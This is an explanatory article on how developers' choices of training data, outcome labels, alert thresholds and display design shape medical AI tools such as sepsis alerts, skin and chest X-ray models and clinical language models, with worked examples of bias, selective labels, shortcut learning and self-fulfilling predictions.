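# How developers' choices shape medical AI: training data, outcome definitions and physician overrides

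## From patient records to a recommendation on the physician's screen

Medical AI tools estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of a dangerous infection or whether a scan shows a tumour, and present the estimate to a clinician. Most of them rely on machine learning. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a program finds which patterns in the records go with which outcome. The physician usually sees a number, a coloured banner or a few lines of advice. By then other people have chosen whose records to use, what outcome to predict, how high a risk must be before the tool interrupts anyone, and how much work it takes to refuse the advice.

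A hypothetical hospital alert for sepsis shows these choices in order. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the immune system reacts to an infection so violently that organs begin to fail. Treatment works best when it starts early, according to WHO's *Sepsis* (2024), but the common signs (fever, a fast pulse, confusion) also appear in many patients who have something else. That is why software that checks every patient's record around the clock is appealing.

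### Records, label and model

The developers start by defining the model's purpose. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, recommends that they specify the patients, the health outcome, the setting, the user, and the clinical decision that the prediction will inform. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* (2025) adds "time zero", the moment from which the model predicts. For the invented alert, the patients are adults in the emergency department or on a ward, the outcome is sepsis within the next eight hours, and the decision is whether to order tests and antibiotics now.

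The developers next gather training data, the past patient records from which the model learns. Suppose they take 200,000 admissions from three large city hospitals because those hospitals agreed to share them. Patients who seldom go to those hospitals will be scarce in the training data, no matter which hospital later buys the alert.

The developers then need to classify each past patient as having had sepsis or not. The target is what they want to know, namely whether the patient's organs were failing because of an infection. No single entry in the record contains this information, so they construct a label, the recorded value that the model will learn to predict.

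One example of such a label comes from the sepsis model supplied by Epic Systems, a company that sells health-record software to hospitals. The model is now in its second version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, give the definition that Epic used to develop it. A patient counts as septic once the record shows an order for a body fluid culture, an order for antibiotics, and a rise of at least two points on a short score of organ problems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the same product with a different definition, which used a longer organ-failure score, at least two doses of antibiotics, and fixed time windows around the culture. Both teams call their definition Sepsis-3, after an international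 consensus definition from 2016.

Two of the three components of Epic's label depend on what clinicians did. If nobody suspected an infection or ordered a culture, a patient with sepsis is recorded in the training data as not having it. A label that stands in for an unmeasured target is called a proxy. Proxies vary in how closely they match the target. The cost of a patient's care, which developers use when nobody recorded how ill the patient was, is a poor match. For tools that read images, the label is often an expert's opinion, and experts differ. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes a borderline bone marrow cell that experienced haematologists classify differently.

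Once the developers have the records and labels, they fit the model by running a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Epic's second version is a set of "gradient-boosted trees". Each tree is a short chain of questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110 or the patient is over 70, and each new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. Its developers started from 900 candidate variables, and the finished model has 66 features. Like the invented alert, it produces a risk score between 0 and 100 for each patient and recalculates it every 15 minutes.

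### Testing and the threshold

The developers test the alert on patients whose records they kept out of the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 of these patients, and 30 developed sepsis. Each patient counts once, by their highest score before sepsis began or, if they never developed it, before discharge. The developers must also pick a threshold, the score above which the alert fires. The results below, for two thresholds, are invented.

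| | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who trigger an alert | 100 | 250 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 20 | 27 |
| Sensitivity | 20 of 30 (67%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Specificity | 890 of 970 (92%) | 747 of 970 (77%) |
| Positive predictive value | 20 of 100 (20%) | 27 of 250 (11%) |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is the measure physicians notice during a shift. At a threshold of 40, four in five alerts are for patients who will not develop sepsis. Lowering the threshold to 20 identifies seven more patients with sepsis but adds 143 false alerts.

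Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If *p* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When 3% of patients develop sepsis, 20% of the alerts at a threshold of 40 are for patients who develop it. At a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, that share rises to about 34% with the same software, assuming sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

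The area under the curve summarises a model's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. The test group contains 30 × 970 = 29,100 such pairs; if the septic patient has the higher score in 24,735 of them, the area is 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The area measures only how well the model ranks patients, not whether its scores are too high or too low.

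That second property is calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 develop sepsis. Halving every prediction would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the area under the curve, unchanged. A physician should also know whether the number on the screen is a probability. Tuttle and colleagues note that Epic's score is not one. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

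Testing a model on held-back records from the same hospitals is only a first step. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (2019) distinguishes three main stages: deriving the model, validating it on patients from elsewhere, and measuring whether using it changes patient care. A hospital can also run a new alert in silent mode, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. Tufts Medicine, a hospital system in the Boston area, was running Epic's second version this way when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data.

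Developers can suggest an alert threshold, but the hospital that turns the alert on has to deal with the consequences. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the second version of its sepsis model, and leaves the final choice to each health system. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), two county emergency departments alerted physicians at the threshold Epic had recommended for the first version. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on beds and staff as well as accuracy, because an alert doesn't help if nobody has time to respond to it.

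### The alert and the physician's answer

Someone then has to decide what happens on the screen when a score crosses the threshold. A window might block the physician's work, or a small flag might appear beside the patient's name. The order for antibiotics may already be ticked, and refusing may take one click or a typed explanation. These decisions are part of choice architecture, the way options are presented to a decision maker, including their defaults, order, wording and the effort each one takes. Two hospitals can use the same model and threshold and still present their staff with quite different choices.

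Who receives the alert is also a design choice. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) describes a hospital team that built its own sepsis model and sent the alerts to rapid-response nurses because the team had learned from an earlier system that frontline staff were already tired of alerts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), a review of the field, treats the choice of recipient as central and finds that researchers address it inconsistently. Many hospitals also let clinicians mute an alert for some hours after judging it false.

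The invented alert fires for a 60-year-old man two hours after surgery, with a fast pulse and a slight fever. His physician examines him, attributes the signs to pain and the operation, and dismisses the recommendation to start antibiotics. This is an override, which means a decision to reject or change what the tool recommends, or to act when it recommended nothing. A physician who starts antibiotics for a patient with a score of 12 has therefore also overridden the tool, even though no alert appeared and there was no button to press.

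The opposite risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. A physician might give the man antibiotics only because the banner was red, or walk past a confused, shivering patient because no banner appeared. Gitau thinks the danger is greatest when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, as is often the case on a busy ward.

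### Who decides, and what is left to the physician

For a tool that a hospital buys, the decisions usually fall as follows.

| Stage | In the invented alert | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sepsis within eight hours, in adults | Vendor |
| Training data | 200,000 admissions at three city hospitals | Vendor; also the hospital, if it adjusts the model to its own records |
| Label | Culture order, antibiotic order, worsening organ score | Vendor |
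| Model | Decision trees, with a new score every 15 minutes | Vendor |
| Testing | 1,000 held-back patients, then a silent run | Vendor, then hospital |
| Threshold | A score of 40 | Hospital, sometimes on the vendor's advice |
| Display | Recipient, wording, ticked orders, muting | Vendor and hospital |
| Response | Accept or override | Clinician |

The division of choices between vendors and hospitals varies. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had adjusted Epic's model to their own past patients before using it, and a hospital that builds its own tool also makes the choices a vendor would otherwise make. Buying is more common, however. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. Among those with predictive AI, 80% had at least some of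 it from the company that supplies their health-record software, and 50% had built some themselves. When asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force and 60% named heads of divisions or departments.

Physicians on the ward typically see the tool as a window in software the hospital already runs. The vendor chose the outcome label years earlier, and a committee set the threshold before the alert went live. The window doesn't necessarily show either choice. A physician may see a score of 47 without knowing that "sepsis" was defined in the training data partly by whether another physician had ordered a culture.

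With this division of labour, a medical tool runs into what AI researchers call the alignment problem. Training fits a system to the outcome its developers specified, which may differ from what patients and physicians want. The difference can come from measurement, as with the septic patients whom nobody tested, but it can also remain when the prediction is perfectly accurate. For example, a woman with terminal cancer may have asked for comfort care only. If her score is 80 and she does have sepsis, the tool will recommend blood tests and intravenous drugs that she has refused, and her physician is right to override the alert. The hospital could later change the threshold and the vendor could train a new model, but the override is the last point at which a person can correct the difference for this patient.

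### The tools in use in 2026

Predictive alerts like the invented one are now common in US hospitals. Chang and colleagues reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The share was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, organisations representing 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

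Software that reads medical images makes up most of the AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised as medical devices. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, with radiology accounting for 77.5% of those from the last three years. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, put the total at more than 1,600 by September 2026. These totals include separate authorisations for updated versions of the same product, and they are a poor guide to how many hospitals use each device.

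Language models that advise clinicians have spread fastest. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions in ordinary prose with references, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. The company supplied the data and three of its employees co-authored the study, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* In March 2026 the New York hospital group Mount Sinai announced that it would offer the service inside its health records system, as Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports.

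The stages are different for such a system. The physician starts the exchange by asking a question, so there is no alert threshold, and no single label corresponds to a good answer. Developers still choose which journals and guidelines the system draws on and how it words its advice. Overrides are harder to detect, because a physician who reads an answer and does something else may leave no record of the disagreement. Regulators are still working out how to test these products. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. One idea in the paper is to assess such a device somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess physicians, by testing its competence first on benchmarks and then in the clinic.

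## Which patients are in the training data

A model is trained on one set of patients and then used on others, who may differ in age, skin colour, illness or the hospital that treats them. The hypothetical sepsis alert was trained on patients from three city hospitals. Whether it works well at a rural hospital depends on how the patients there differ from the city patients, and on whether anyone checks its performance there.

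### How missing patients lead to errors

Fitting reduces the model's total error across all training patients, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a group makes up 5% of 10,000 training patients, and an adjustment to the model would prevent 1 error per 100 patients in the majority but cause 10 more per 100 in the small group. The adjustment would prevent 95 errors and cause 50, so the fitting program would make it.

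An overall test result can then conceal the harm. Suppose the developers test the alert on 1,000 patients with sepsis.

| | Patients with sepsis | Flagged by the alert | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Small group | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |

The alert misses half of the septic patients in the small group, but its overall sensitivity is only two percentage points lower than its sensitivity for the majority. If it missed all 50, overall sensitivity would still be 85.5%. Many test sets are also too small to reveal the problem. The test described earlier had 30 patients with sepsis, and a 5% group would account for only one or two of them.

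Differences in disease frequency and equipment also cause errors. A skin model trained mostly on cancers, with few cases of eczema, may do badly in a clinic where eczema is common, whatever the patients' skin colour. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that scanners differ in contrast and resolution, and that the angle at which a technician holds an ultrasound probe changes the measurements. According to *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a 2026 review, about 75% of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe, and most were made on machines from a few large manufacturers.

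Researchers can measure the effect of missing patients directly by removing a group from the training data and retraining the model, as one team did with Black patients in a set of knee X-rays. More often, they test a finished model on each group separately.

### Early evidence, 2020 to 2022

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, three Stanford researchers, examined where training patients lived, which Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) calls an understudied source of bias. They reviewed five years of articles on diagnostic uses of deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of calculation. Stanford HAI reported that, among US studies whose patients the researchers could locate, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and some 60% used patients from those states alone. Thirty-four states did not appear. *Validation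 of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* puts the number of studies at 56. It also describes a test of software for detecting bleeding in the brain that used scans from 44 states, so wider samples are possible, at least for testing.

Knowing where a dataset's patients live shows who is missing, but not whether a model makes more errors on them. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large US collections of chest X-rays and on a combined set of 707,626 images. They then calculated the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom a model labelled as having "no finding". In the collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance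 for those on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. These groups also had fewer false alarms, so the models were labelling them healthy too readily rather than making more errors of every kind.

Women made up 48% of the Boston images, so scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. The team suspected the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports and which may repeat omissions in those reports. Disease frequency could also contribute. If young patients in the training data are usually healthy, a model may give young patients lower scores, and a single threshold for everyone then misses more of those who are ill. In the third collection, from a research hospital that selects its patients, the most underdiagnosed groups were instead men and people over 80, though the estimate for the over-80s rested on very few images.

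Skin photographs are a clearer example of patients missing from training data. For the preprint of *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy result. They matched patients with the darkest skin to patients with the lightest by diagnosis, age and sex, and tested how well three existing models separated cancers from harmless lesions. The table gives the area under the curve (0.5 is chance).

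| Model | Its original test | All 656 photographs | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At the threshold taken from its original test data, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. Each group contained fewer than 50 cancers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Skin tone does not explain most of the overall drop in performance, because the models did badly even on light skin. This was partly because the collection included uncommon diseases. Without them, ModelDerm's area under the curve rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Three dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye also missed more cancers on dark skin, which is a problem for any developer who uses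 such judgements as labels.

### Whether newer models still have these gaps

Many newer imaging models are foundation models, which learn general patterns from a very large collection of data before being adapted to a task. Some learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and need no separate disease labels, which might spare them some human labelling errors. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these, CheXzero, on five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On a set of 666 images, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists, or better, for several conditions, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. In the Boston collection, it too was more likely to label women, Black patients and younger adults as healthy when they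 were ill. The study is recent, but CheXzero dates from 2022, so the results don't show how the newest products behave.

For skin disease, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that the area under the curve was on average 0.07 lower on darker skin. Public training images still underrepresent darker skin and children. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public collections into 1.1 million images and estimated that 5.8% show the two darkest of six skin types, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. A program inferred the skin type for nearly all the images, so the estimate is approximate, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Children appear in 3.0% of the images but make up 31.2%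 of patients.

Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining gap comes from skin colour. A Google and Stanford study, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from clinics near San Francisco. Errors were associated with certain categories of disease but not with age, sex or skin type. However, only 63 cases were recorded as involving the two darkest skin types, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

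Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, using public data. A model trained on skin cancers had an accuracy, averaged over the categories, of 0.62 on images like those it was trained on and 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions absent from its training data. On the Stanford photographs, the four models tested had gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 between their best and worst skin-tone groups, and the group with the darkest skin did not always have the lowest score.

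The findings of Kunwor and colleagues and Daneshjou and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Kunwor and colleagues trained the last step of each model on some of the Stanford photographs before testing it on the rest, so every model had already learned from dark skin, unlike the older models. Together, the studies suggest that developers need training photographs that cover both the right diseases and the right skin tones, and that adding more photographs of cancer on dark skin will do little for a patient with eczema.

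Language models learn from text, which may rarely mention a group or may describe it mainly through stereotypes. The review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) concludes that such models have perpetuated race-based inequities and attributes this to unrepresentative training data. It also reports significant errors by AI translation tools in clinical settings, which would affect patients who do not speak the hospital's main language. These failures are harder to trace to missing patients than failures in models trained on X-rays, because nobody can count the patients in text gathered from many sources.

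### Remedies and their limits

Collecting more data helps if the new records differ from the old ones. Gröger and colleagues measured how much each year's new skin images differed from those already public. Although researchers added more than a million images between 2017 and 2025, most years' additions were little more novel than a random resample of the existing pool. Images of common moles and tumours on fair skin kept accumulating, while images of nail disease and childhood conditions on dark skin stayed rare. To fill such gaps, developers need partnerships with clinics that see these patients, and the patients' consent. In one survey that Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite, 64% of patients from racial and ethnic minorities were comfortable with developers using their medical data to train AI.

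Reweighting makes errors in a small group count for more during fitting. In the example above, if each patient in the 5% group counted twice, the adjustment would cause 100 weighted errors and prevent 95, so the program would reject it. But reweighting adds no information, and if a group has only a handful of patients, a heavy weight can make the model memorise them. When Daneshjou and colleagues retrained DeepDerm with methods designed to improve fairness, the gap between light and dark skin did not shrink. Retraining on the diverse photographs closed the gap, with areas of 0.72 for the lightest skin and 0.74 for the darkest, though all of these photographs came from the same clinics. Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe a better result for heart tracings, where a fairness constraint greatly reduced the differences by sex, race and age while modestly lowering overall performance. Such methods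 probably work best when the data already contain enough patients from each group to learn from.

A hospital can also retrain part of a model on its own patients. In a study by Rikhye and colleagues, the original model's first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis 74% of the time for photographs taken by clinicians and 71% for those taken by patients. After the team added examples of rarer conditions and retrained only the final layer, these figures rose to 86% and 84%. Kunwor and colleagues found that about ten labelled photographs per disease category gave most of the achievable improvement, provided the starting model had already been trained on dermatology, but the best model still scored only 0.41 across seven categories. Retraining also requires reliable diagnoses for the local cases, and a small hospital may have no dermatologist to provide them.

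Judging any of these remedies requires subgroup testing, which means reporting a tool's performance separately for each group of patients. Every group must include enough ill patients, and the number of groups multiplies when testers combine age, sex, ethnicity and insurance. Which group fares worse can also depend on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that ill women were more likely than ill men to be called healthy, yet a "no finding" result was more often correct for women. When illness rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise every error rate at once, so testers have to decide which error does the most harm.

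The test patients must also be new to the model. Gröger and colleagues found near-identical images in several supposedly separate skin-image collections, so some "external" tests may reuse images from the training data. The skin-tone categories can also be crude. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, notes that the Fitzpatrick scale, the six-type classification used in most of these skin studies, was not designed as a general measure of skin tone.

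Buyers can't judge a tool's training data if developers don't record which patients are in it. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 studies of clinical AI, found that 84% gave no ethnic breakdown of their patients; among US studies the share was 44%. STANDING Together, an international initiative, published consensus recommendations in December 2024 to address this omission. It asks people who compile health datasets to describe who is in them, who is missing, and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. It asks developers who use the data to identify groups that a tool might serve badly and to report how it performs for them. Documentation doesn't improve the model itself, so it is useful only if somebody acts on it. For example, a hospital that sees that a skin model was trained on very few children can test it on children before using it on them.

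### The objection that group data say little about one patient

Paragon Health Institute, a US health-policy organisation, argues that assessing training data is a poor use of money. Independent assessors are expensive, which favours rich hospitals over rural ones, and their findings may be out of date after the next software update. Physicians often neglect drug labels, so they are unlikely to read a description of the training data before each scan. Paragon's main objection is that a patient's scan may be ordinary or unusual regardless of how well the data represent the patient's group. It proposes software that would compare each patient's image with the training and testing images and warn the physician if it is an outlier.

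The point about individuals is correct, and the chest X-ray results support it, since the models underdiagnosed women even though women were well represented. But the proposed alternative, a similarity check, would probably have missed this error too, because women's X-rays would not have looked like outliers in a collection that was nearly half female. Only comparing the model's answers with patients' actual conditions, group by group, reveals that kind of error. Paragon Health Institute itself says that an outlier warning does not predict failure and that the proposal still needs empirical testing. The cost objection is strongest against hiring an assessor for every hospital, but a vendor can document its data and test its model on each subgroup once per version, and all its customers can read the results.

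### Who writes and grades a language model's answers

Developers of language models that advise clinicians select physicians as well as patients. After a model has learned from a large body of text, physicians may write example answers for it to imitate, and may compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Other physicians write grading rubrics, lists of points that a good answer should contain or avoid, which developers use to test a model and sometimes to train it.

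The results of each task reflect the habits of the person who does it. For a question about a feverish child, a physician in Boston might write a rubric that rewards advice on fluids and warning signs but gives no credit for a malaria test. An answer that leaves out the test would get full marks, even though it could be dangerous in a district where malaria is common. Specialists may likewise reward a referral that a rural physician cannot arrange. As with the 5% group, a small minority of raters has little effect on the average, so if 95 of 100 raters work in well-equipped city hospitals, their preferences will dominate.

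OpenAI's HealthBench, a public test released in 2025, is an example of wider recruitment. It grades answers to 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Readers cannot tell from the number of countries how many rubrics came from each, or how well the physicians knew the conditions in which a given patient would receive care. Useful documentation would therefore give the writers' and raters' specialties, countries, languages and practice settings, and explain how the developers settled disagreements between them. A hospital considering a medical AI system could also have its own physicians write some of the test questions and rubrics, based on the patients they see.

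## How past testing and treatment distort the records

Hospital records show what happened to patients after physicians had decided whom to test and how to treat them. A model fitted to these records learns the effects of those decisions along with the course of the disease, which can make its predictions misleading even if the dataset includes every kind of patient. The usual accuracy tests often don't reveal this problem because they use patients from the same records.

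### Treatment that hides risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced rules that people could read, including one that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because physicians usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

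Consider a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with both asthma and pneumonia. Of the 900 who go to intensive care, 45 die (5%), and of the 100 who receive ordinary care, 25 die (25%). Overall, 7% die, compared with 10.9% of all patients in one of the project's real datasets. A model that predicts a 7% risk of death for patients with asthma fits the records correctly. But if a hospital sends them home because of that prediction, they lose the intensive care that kept the death rate low.

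The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could tell how they reached their predictions. On one dataset their area under the curve was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each item in the record a fixed weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because they knew how to correct the networks for asthma but not what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

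Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients to train a newer type of readable model that graphs how each characteristic contributes to the risk score. Its area under the curve was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma still lowered the score. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the team suspected that earlier or more intensive care explained those results too.

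### Outcomes known only for the patients physicians tested

If a label comes from a test result, only the patients whom a physician chose to test have a label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients look identical in the record. Physicians test the 100 whose appearance worries them and find 20 heart attacks, while 9 of the other 900 patients are also having one. A model trained only on the tested patients will estimate a 20% risk for everyone, although the true figure is 2.9%. If the developers instead label all untested patients as healthy, including the nine having heart attacks, the model will estimate a 2% risk. A sepsis label that requires a culture order similarly counts patients as free of sepsis if no physician ordered a culture.

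Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this problem in 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on two-thirds of the visits to predict whether testing would reveal a blocked artery in the heart. In the remaining third, many patients with a high predicted risk had gone untested. This didn't prove that the physicians were wrong, because they had information the model lacked, such as how ill the patient looked. Some patients also had electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, which the main model did not use. Adding these tracings lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of that group. If the researchers had filled in the missing test results with the main model's predictions, they would probably have exaggerated the number of missed heart attacks.

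They looked instead at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Those with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines, and a third of these problems were fatal. Many of these patients had not even received an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. That suggests the physicians had overlooked the risk, rather than recognised it and judged the patient too frail for treatment.

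Some shifts of staff order more tests than others, and a patient's arrival time determines which staff they see. The researchers therefore also compared patients who arrived at similar times but saw staff with different testing habits. Across all patients, extra testing had no statistically significant effect on health. Among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had a death rate 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower over the following year.

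This comparison is close to an experiment if the shifts with more testing did not also give better care in other ways. The patients' recorded characteristics were similar across shifts, which helps, but that is little evidence about whether the staff differed. The findings support the model's prediction that some untested patients were in danger, though they don't establish how many. Depending on the policy that Mullainathan and Obermeyer simulated, the number of untested patients who should have been tested was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number who were tested. Unnecessary testing was easier to establish, since tested patients have results. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

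### Shortcuts in medical images

An X-ray contains traces of the hospital that took it, such as the scanner's contrast or the lettering in a corner. If one hospital has many more ill patients than another, a model can reduce its errors by recognising the hospital. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not a sign of it.

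Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

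The combined figure was so high because, in roughly three out of four pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, the ill one came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an area under the curve of 0.861. A separate model correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

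To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | Area under the curve, same two sources | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
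| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As a patient's hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the model seemed to improve at the hospitals it was trained on, but its results in Indiana got worse. The Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those figures are imprecise. The networks are old, but training still encourages newer ones to use the hospital as a clue whenever developers pool data from hospitals with very different rates of disease.

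The problem remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a model could tell their images apart with no errors on the test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the scanner to help predict the disease.

Treatment leaves traces in images as well. Physicians often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and the tube shows on later X-rays. A model trained on these X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. In an emergency department, it could then miss patients who have no tube yet and still need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might perform well at other hospitals too, because they also use chest tubes. Testers there would not find the fault unless they looked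 separately at untreated patients.

### Predictions that come true because physicians act on them

Once a hospital starts using a model, the predictions can change the outcomes that later go into the records. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because people find it credible enough to act on. The definition includes cases in which a patient who was predicted to die would have died anyway, and the prediction changed only how they died. Either way, the prediction looks correct afterwards, and physicians can't tell from the death whether treatment would have helped.

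Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example. Machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body are scarce, so a hospital offers them only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds the machine and the patient dies. After several years, the developers retrain the model on the new records, and its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. If the machines have improved in the meantime, nobody finds out that these patients could now benefit.

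*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a model's accuracy after deployment can fail to detect such harm. In its example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and now wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to keep treating only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a worse prognosis and the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the wrong group.

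The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | Deaths | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (past care) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
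| Slow-growing only (the model's policy) | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |

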